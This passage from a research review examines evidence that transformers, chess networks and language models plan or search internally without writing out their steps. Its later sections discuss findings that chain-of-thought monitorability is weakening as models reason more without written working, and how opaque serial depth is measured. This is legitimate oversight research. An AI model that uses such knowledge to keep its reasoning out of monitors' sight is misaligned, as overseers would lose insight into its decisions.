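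After language training alone, Qwen3-8B did no better on these trees than a strategy that picks unvisited points at random, and it did worse with its written reasoning switched on. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it on UCT-guided searches for a different task, finding a target academic paper through links between co-authors. Its success rate rose from 26% to 50%. Attaching UCT to the original model gave only 29%, so the fine-tuning must have improved more than the choice of where to look next.

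### Correct routes after invalid traces

A network that writes a valid A* trace for a new maze generates options, evaluates them and chooses, so it searches even though it learned the procedure by imitation. This holds only if its answer depends on the trace. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by pairing each training maze with its correct route but the A* trace of a different maze, placed before the route. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 squares. The table shows how often each network found a legal route to the goal.

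| Training mazes | Training text | New mazes of the same kind | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Answers only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| No loops | Correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| No loops | Swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct traces | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Swapped traces | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search, yet they did as well as the others or better, so they cannot have worked out the route in their written text. The text gave them more positions at which to compute, but text unrelated to the maze carries no intermediate results forward, so it should not lengthen the chain of computation as a real trace does. Valmeekam and colleagues do not fully explain the gain. They found that swapping only some of the traces hurt accuracy, while swapping nearly all restored it, and they suggest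 that consistent training text matters more than correct content. A network that does not use its trace may also be unaffected by errors in it.

Despite the results with swapped traces, correct traces did teach the network more than the style of A*. When the network trained on them solved a new maze without loops, its trace passed a strict check of every operation 97.7% of the time. But A* works on any maze, and this network solved none of the cave-like ones, so what it learned was tied to its training distribution. In the network trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on similar mazes from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

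This makes shorter traces weaker evidence of better search, especially since Valmeekam and colleagues report the same mismatch between traces and solutions in Lehnert and colleagues' original model. Newly solved puzzles are stronger evidence of improvement, but they do not show whether the written search or the computation behind it improved. The priming results do not settle this either. Placeholder text did not help Llama, but Llama had to find successful attempts itself, whereas the maze networks were given 500,000 correct routes. A more direct test would change a trace partway through, for instance by recording an open corridor as a dead end. A network that relies on its written search should then choose another route.

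## Chess networks trained without explicit search

Researchers chose or built the mazes, graphs and number games to study learning. Chess networks are closer to large AI systems, because their developers train them to perform well at a task that mixes many skills, including calculation in some positions and general judgement in others. The networks discussed here choose a move without writing out steps or exploring a tree of future positions. Most of them learned from engines that do search, so their training data contained the results of searches but not the steps.

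### Strong play from predicted evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues collected 10 million games from the website Lichess for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This took the equivalent of 24 years of continuous computation and produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction. The program therefore compares the possible first moves, and the network only evaluates one move at a time.

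The table compares the transformers with other engines. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.

| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
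| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

In fast games on Lichess, the largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people, which the paper calls grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, noting that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games. The transformer also had a little help on Lichess from Stockfish, which chose among its five best moves when all of them looked almost certain to win. Otherwise, the network might switch between ways of winning and never finish the game.

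Performance depended on both network size and the amount of training data. Networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted when trained on 10,000 games, but not on 100,000 or a million, where larger networks generally solved more puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with two and four layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%. Because the deeper networks had narrower layers, the plateau does not show that further steps of computation were useless. The lower score with four layers than with two suggests that something besides depth affected the results.

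Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the network cannot have memorised most of the answers. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximation of Stockfish's search-based algorithm, but their results show only that it approximates Stockfish's evaluations. The network might produce these evaluations by following lines of play internally or by recognising thousands of patterns that tend to win or lose. A larger network has room for both longer calculations and more patterns, so the scaling results fit either explanation.

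*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) found that a chess transformer with 270 million parameters consistently chose legal moves in positions very different from its training data, and good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. The network had evidently learned rules that carry over to new positions, but a network can apply such rules without looking ahead, so these results leave open whether it searches.

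### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues looked for internal evidence of search in the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it learned to match the choices of a tree search guided by an earlier network. It treats each square as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores at each square.

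The illustrative position below requires the same kind of look-ahead as their puzzles. Capital letters are White's pieces and lowercase letters are Black's. K is a king, R a rook, N a knight and P a pawn.

```
8  . . . . . . r k
7  . . . . . . p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . R . N . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White should move the knight to g6, giving check. Black's king has no free square, so the pawn on h7 has to capture the knight. This opens the h-file, and the rook gives checkmate from h4. A rule that counts pieces would reject the knight move because it loses a knight. If the network looks ahead, the information it stores at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

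Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a solution of at least three moves, counting both players'. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, while a much weaker network gave none of them more than 10%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, since otherwise the later moves would depend on a guess. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it.

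They then used activation patching, replacing the network's activity on one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered position. The square that mattered most was the altered square in the early layers and the landing square of the first move (g6 in the example) in the last layers. In between, the landing square of the third move (h4) had an unusually large effect. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. In log odds, the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle had less than a third of this effect on average.

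A single attention head in layer 12 carries much of this information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set only the connection between those two squares to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the odds by at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

They also identified 78 heads whose attention follows the way knights, bishops or rooks move. Such heads could work out what a piece would attack after a future move. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped the heads that matched the piece making the third move from reading the square where it lands. In 60% of these puzzles, this reduced the correct move's odds at least as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 18% would. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, which makes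 the result hard to explain as general damage to the network. Together with the probes that predicted the third move's landing square, this result is good evidence that Leela's choice depends on where later moves lead.

Because Jenner and colleagues tested selected puzzles, their results show that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary games. The effects were also weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares, and the single connection in layer 12 then mattered less than the head's other connections. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they claim that Leela looks ahead, but not that it searches.

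### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis of the same network to the fifth and seventh moves of a solution. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect, and probes predicted that square only slightly better than probes on a random network. Seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent, are therefore close to the limit of what these methods can detect.

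The results depended strongly on the type of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player then moved to a different square, as in the example above. It responded to this pattern both at the start of a solution and two moves later, which suggests that the network can reuse the same mechanism along a line. It was more active in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in lines that did not. No single head had a strong effect in three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a new square.

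To test whether Leela considers alternative lines, Cruz looked for puzzles with two first moves that Leela gave a probability of at least 30% each. Each first move had to be followed by a predictable reply and a predictable third move, and the player's four moves across the two lines had to land on different squares. Only about 600 of four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, which means the network was processing the later consequences of both options.

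This tests part of what Jenner and colleagues did not. But the probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so weakening one move strengthens the others. Each line might affect only the score of its own first move, with the two competing only when the network turns its scores into probabilities. That could still count as a simple form of search if each score reflects where its line leads. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

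Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found further signs of parallel processing in a newer Leela network. They re-expressed its activity as a set of sparse features and identified the 100 features that most affected each of its two top-ranked moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by only 7%, and features affected others in the same set more than those in the other set. The network's design encourages this separation, because it calculates each move's final score from only the squares where the move starts and ends. Separate features also do not necessarily represent future moves, although Lin and colleagues did trace a line of look-ahead in one example.

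### Correct moves that later layers override

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines whether Leela always uses the result of its look-ahead. The researchers applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers, which showed the move it would have chosen if the computation had stopped there. In many puzzles, the output from an intermediate layer was the winning move, but the final output was a different one. In the example above, this would mean favouring the knight sacrifice in a middle layer and then playing a quiet king move.

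Nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues used yielded 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involved sacrifices, and in 68% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Almost half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

A middle layer might have favoured the right move because of a crude rule such as "give check", so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and probes predicted it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. They also cut the connection in layer 12 in puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still favoured the correct move. The correct move lost its top place in 30% of these puzzles. Look-ahead was therefore helping to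 produce the correct move before later layers favoured another.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the rejection to a learned bias toward safe play. By Stockfish's older hand-written measures, late layers favour attack less and the player's own safety more. When the researchers altered the activity in layer 13 to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than restore overridden answers. The experiment supports the safety explanation but does not show exactly how the override happens.

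Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and it favored the correct move in 99.4% of them, so incorrect targets do not explain the failures. The late layers also improve play overall. A player using the second-to-last layer had a tournament rating of 1670, while the full network reached 2268. A preference for safety probably helps in most games but hurts in the rare positions that call for a sacrifice.

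These results suggest that a working look-ahead mechanism may not decide a network's answer, because other parts of the network may outweigh it. A wrong answer therefore does not show that the network lacks look-ahead, and an experiment that measures only the share of puzzles solved could underestimate how much look-ahead a network has learned. To predict what a network will do, researchers also need to know which other parts can outweigh the mechanism, and in which situations.

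### The missing training comparison

Ruoss and colleagues varied network size and training data but did not look inside their networks. The studies of Leela's internals examined networks that others had trained. More recent experiments come closer to combining the two approaches, but none varies a training condition and measures look-ahead inside the resulting networks.

In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied what the network had to predict. They trained transformers with about 7 million parameters on positions from 10,000 games. A network trained to predict only the next move matched Stockfish's choice 22.1% of the time. A diffusion model trained to fill in the next four moves and the positions between them matched it 41.3% of the time. An ordinary transformer trained to predict the same moves and positions reached 27.4%, and a diffusion model that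 predicted the moves without the positions reached 15.1%. The benefit of predicting further ahead therefore depended on the type of model and on whether it also predicted positions. The diffusion model also used more computation, because it refined its answer over 20 rounds, and it looked ahead because its training explicitly required it to.

Miłosz and colleagues varied how a Leela network continued to learn from games against itself. When rewarded only for results, the network became better at short checkmates, but its probability of producing a complete five-move checkmate fell to 7% of the original value. The only version of the training that improved on the original network at every length of checkmate penalised it for abandoning moves it had originally rated as promising. Another network, trained only on puzzles, made the largest tactical gains but lost about 260 rating points in full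 games. Training can therefore affect short and long solutions differently, and puzzle scores are a poor guide to overall strength. The study measured only which solutions the networks produced, so it does not show whether they represented later moves when choosing the first.

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) looked inside Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of a chosen rating, and changed its input instead of its training. When Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the attention heads that mattered for a move lay deeper in the network on average, by up to 0.88 of a layer for one type of attack. The shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves, so using deeper layers does not necessarily mean looking further ahead.

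A direct experiment would train chess networks with different amounts of data or different numbers of layers, then apply the tests by Jenner and colleagues to each. Choosing the puzzles would be difficult, because those tests used puzzles that the network solves, and a weak network may solve only those that need little look-ahead. The forgotten puzzles partly address this problem, because they show that the tests can also detect look-ahead when the network's final answer is wrong.

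## From small tasks to frontier language models

A chess network trains on a single game in which looking ahead often helps, whereas a language model trains on all kinds of text, where planning competes with many other skills for the same parameters. Researchers looking for plans inside language models have mostly used tasks with a predictable end point, such as a rhyme, so that they know which future word to look for.

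### A rhyme chosen in advance

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* summarises an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found a feature for "rabbit" inside the model that controlled the rhyme. When they changed the planned word, the words leading up to it also changed.

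The feature therefore drives both forward and backward planning, since it shapes the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. A line ending in "habit" would also rhyme but would need different words in the middle.

This result concerns one closed model, whose internal activity outside researchers cannot examine. Later studies used open models of several sizes, so researchers could also test at what size such plans begin to appear.

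### "A" or "an"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The main task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". "A" was correct in most of the sentences, so a model that always wrote "a" would score well overall. The study therefore scored the two articles separately. All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but they differed in how often they got "an" right.

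| Parameters (billions) | Writes "an" where it is correct | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 | Never | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 | Sometimes, more often in the larger model | Far fewer active when the model fails |
| 14 | More than 80% of the time | Many active whether it succeeds or fails |

The study then edited these features. Switching them off in sentences a model had got right made "an" less likely. Multiplying their activity by five in sentences a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models evidently have parts of the mechanism but do not activate it reliably. Neither edit had much effect where the right answer was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default and need no plan for it.

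A second task makes it less likely that the model treats "an accountant" as a single two-token unit, which would require no planning. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to choose "is" or "are" before it writes the number, and "is 1 dog left" is hardly a stock phrase. The smaller models could work out the number but still produced errors such as "there are 1 dog" because they failed to use it when choosing the verb.

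This is good evidence that planning improves with size within one family of models, but the plans are very short. The models also did worse on a third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

### Longer plans in couplets

The same study generated 985 first lines of couplets and had the models write the second lines. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, and about 80% if matching vowels were enough. In one of its couplets, "stayed" at the end of the first line led to "laid" at the end of the second. The analysis suggests that the larger models usually find the rhyme late:

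1. The model starts the second line with little planning.
2. Features that indicate the approaching end of a line of poetry become active.
3. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features represent the sound "-ayed".
4. The sound features become active in the second line and make rhyming words more likely.

To test for planning, the study suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and amplified those of a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of attempts, so the features do affect a later word. If the models had also planned backward from that word, they would have written a second line that led up to the new rhyme. To check this, the study removed the last word from the steered lines and from the original lines, then had the models complete both while still steering them towards the new rhyme.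 The models were equally likely to produce it in both cases, so steering had changed the second lines, but not in a way that made the new rhyme fit better.

The models sometimes planned a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When the study amplified such features while the models continued children's stories, the larger models more often adapted the preceding words to fit. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the results depended on how strongly the study amplified them.

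Ma and Rui compared more than ten model sizes from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In Gemma-3, probes at the line break outperformed probes one token later by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the largest models showed a clear advantage. However, replacing the activity at the line break redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

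In that model, the information moves from one token position to another. Up to about layer 30, replacing the activity at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme. After that, the activity at the line break has more influence. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters but shows no such shift, so size alone does not explain the shift. Gemma's 63% success rate comes from only five pairs of couplets, with individual rates from 40% to 90%.

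One study could redirect Qwen's rhymes from the end of the first line, but the other could not redirect them from the line break. The likely explanation is that Qwen attends to the rhyming word itself when it needs a rhyme, and makes little use of the copy at the line break. This would constrain Qwen's last word, but Qwen need not have chosen that word in advance.

None of the experiments on Qwen and Gemma tested whether a model compares several possible endings, so they are evidence about plans but not about search. They also suggest that language models learn to plan piecemeal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found no general planning mechanism shared by the articles and the couplets. It proposes that a model learns to plan for a common pattern first, because this improves its predictions most, and learns to plan for rarer ones only if it has capacity left.

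### The case for extrapolating

Xu and colleagues argue that language models will have to write out complex reasoning. They extrapolate from the models they tested to stronger ones, and from star graphs to complex reasoning in general.

Xu and colleagues point out that their small transformer and the fine-tuned language models went through the same two stages of learning, and that the large models failed only at the second, discovering the full method. This suggests that the small transformer's difficulty was not simply due to a lack of parameters, and that large models face the same difficulty on this task.

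The other evidence is GPT-5.4's look-ahead of seven, which Xu and colleagues obtained by prompting alone. Fine-tuning would probably have given a similar result, because the two methods reached similar look-aheads in the models where the researchers could try both. They conclude that the limit is unlikely to vanish suddenly in the most capable models.

The evidence that these models share an obstacle is stronger than the evidence for any particular limit on look-ahead. Models with similar learning curves may still meet the obstacle at different look-aheads, and prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Three solved examples raised GPT-5.4's look-ahead from five to seven. That gain is as large as the one from the small transformer to a fine-tuned GPT-4o, which suggests that the measured limit depends a good deal on how researchers draw out the ability.

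### Ordinary text as a curriculum

The inference from star graphs to other tasks is weaker. Xu and colleagues trained each model at a single look-ahead, but ordinary text contains problems of many lengths. Textbook exercises can take a line or a page, and collections of programs include short and long functions. A model could learn a method on the short cases and extend it to longer ones.

Two experiments on models from the same family show how much training conditions could matter. Qwen3-32B learned a look-ahead of five when it trained at one look-ahead at a time, while Qwen3-0.6B, with about a fiftieth of the parameters, reached 244 in Huang and colleagues' curriculum experiments. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams described the graphs differently and the smaller model had much more training on the task. Even so, the second result shows that five or seven is not the largest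 look-ahead a transformer of this kind can compute internally.

But nobody arranges ordinary text to extend a model's internal search step by step. The mix of problems in text may be more like the simple random graphs that Saparov and colleagues used, in which long look-aheads were so rare that the network learned to handle only about four steps. Long problems in text also tend to come with worked solutions. A model predicting a worked solution can read each line before it predicts the next, so it has little need to compute the whole chain in one forward pass. Worked solutions could therefore hold back internal planning, much as the visible path did in the star graphs.

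Whether ordinary text works as a curriculum thus depends on how often it includes problems of intermediate length with the steps left out. No one has measured this, but Qwen3-0.6B did worse when it started from random weights, which suggests that models learn something useful from ordinary text.

### Useful shortcuts

Star graphs also lack the partial clues that make most real problems easier. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that proving theorems or writing programs may offer such clues, but they still consider star graphs an informative minimal test. They argue that a model that cannot discover a strategy in such a clean case has a fundamental limit.

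A clean task is easy to analyse but not necessarily easy to learn. To find the last digit of 7^2026, for example, a solver could do more than two thousand multiplications in sequence, or it could notice that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1. Dividing 2,026 by four leaves a remainder of two, so the answer is the second digit in the cycle, 9. A model that has learned the cycle can solve the problem in a few steps, so a limit on consecutive steps would hardly matter.

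Such shortcuts matter for safety as well as for skill, because a model may choose actions with good long-term results by recognising the kind of situation, as the robot agents could do with a learned distance. A low limit on internal search would then not imply an equally low limit on foresight. But these shortcuts work only in cases similar to those covered in training, whereas search can find answers in new ones.

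### Written reasoning and reinforcement learning

The star-graph limit applies to a single forward pass, but frontier models normally write a chain of thought before they answer, and they can use it to search. Sebastian Raschka (2026) gives the example of a model looking for two numbers that add up to 10 and have a product of 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, goes back, and tries 3 and 7. Writing out intermediate steps also made star graphs with a look-ahead of 20 easy to solve.

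We can therefore infer little about what the whole system can plan from a limit on its internal look-ahead. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A model could reach such a score by taking many short internal steps between written ones. If the internal steps remain short, this fits the view of Xu and colleagues that complex reasoning has to appear in text.

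Developers also train frontier models with reinforcement learning, which the star-graph experiments left out. Xu and colleagues avoided it because it usually lets models write intermediate steps, so the experiment would no longer isolate internal planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that reinforcement learning may increase the pressure to plan. In next-token training, a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct word and continues from there, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistake and may lose reward.

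That is a hypothesis, and the pressure could work in the opposite direction, because a model that can earn the same reward by writing down its reasoning has less need to plan internally. The priming experiments showed that reinforcement learning can strengthen written backtracking in models that already do some of it, but they did not test for internal plans. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to apply the same reinforcement learning with and without room for written reasoning, then compare the models' internal plans.

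### New measurements of unwritten reasoning

GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026 and is no longer among the strongest models. Xu and colleagues ran the star-graph test on it with written reasoning switched off. Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, does not offer that setting. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test on the newer model under the same conditions.

Measurements show a large increase in the mathematics AI models can do without writing down any working. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives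 the institute's mathematics figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it managed problems of about six minutes.

The minutes measure how hard the problems are for people, not the time the model takes, and they do not convert into look-ahead. A problem may take a student 40 minutes because it needs a long chain of steps, or because it needs an unusual idea, a theorem that the model remembers, or a lot of arithmetic that a network can do in parallel. The result therefore does not mean that Astra could look almost seven times as far ahead on a star graph. But it is strong evidence against the broader claim that models can do only a little reasoning without writing it out, and that better models hardly improve on this.

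Other work links the increase to ordinary progress in training. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, finds that models reason better without written steps when their underlying language model has lower perplexity, and that some changes in architecture also help. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a perplexity of eight is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to reason without written steps.

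The correlation does not establish the cause, since models with lower perplexity usually also have more parameters and better training data. But developers routinely lower perplexity, so if the relationship continues, unwritten reasoning will keep improving without anyone training for it. In the star-graph experiments, by contrast, far larger models gained only a few steps. General training may help more with mathematics because the problems vary in length and offer partial clues, features that the star graphs lack.

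### Whether extra depth explains the increase

Changes in architecture could also raise the limit by letting a model compute for longer before it writes anything. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure this using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something people can read, such as a written token. Adding layers to an ordinary transformer lengthens the chain, while a looped transformer lengthens it by running the same layers again. In Raschka's example, a small open model called Nanbeige4.2-3B sends its input through 22 layers twice, so it applies 44 layers with the parameters of 22.

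Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Astra uses this method in part of its architecture. Raschka thinks this is likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. He also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

How much doubling the depth would help depends on the task. If each step needs the result of the previous one and the model cannot combine steps, twice the depth allows at most twice as many steps. With path merging, each extra layer can double the distance covered, so even an ordinary 22-layer model has far more depth than it needs for a look-ahead of seven. What training discovered was the limit in the star-graph experiments, and more depth alone would not remove that limit. If Pachocki's figure is right, better use of a similar depth probably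 explains more of Astra's improvement than additional depth does, although nobody has published a comparison that separates the two effects.

### Errors in both directions

The small tasks can make language models look less capable than they are, because the tasks may leave out easier problems and partial clues that a model could build on. The institute's figures for Astra would have badly surprised anyone who took the star-graph results in early 2026 as a forecast for unwritten reasoning in general.

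The same tasks can also make search look more common than it is. Saparov and colleagues' networks were trained on hundreds of millions of examples of one type of puzzle, designed to remove the shortcuts that would have competed with search. In a language model's training data, any one type of problem is much rarer, and learning to solve many others improves the model's predictions more. As a result, models that can plan one word ahead to choose between "a" and "an" usually write most of a line of a couplet before they take its rhyme into account. The Sokoban agents also benefited from a grid-shaped memory, which matches the board and has no close equivalent in an ordinary language model.

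Excluding shortcuts contributes to both errors. It makes a network less likely to solve a small task, so a failure may be due to the lack of clues. It also makes the networks that succeed more likely to use search or something close to it, which they may have learned because they had no alternative.

Researchers could better connect the two kinds of evidence by testing older and newer models on mathematics or programming problems with a known number of dependent steps. Some of the problems would include partial clues, and the models would have to answer without writing out their reasoning. If newer models improved only on the problems with clues, their gains would come mainly from shortcuts. If they also improved on the problems without clues, they would be carrying out longer internal computations, and researchers could then use probes and edits to test whether those computations compare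 alternatives.
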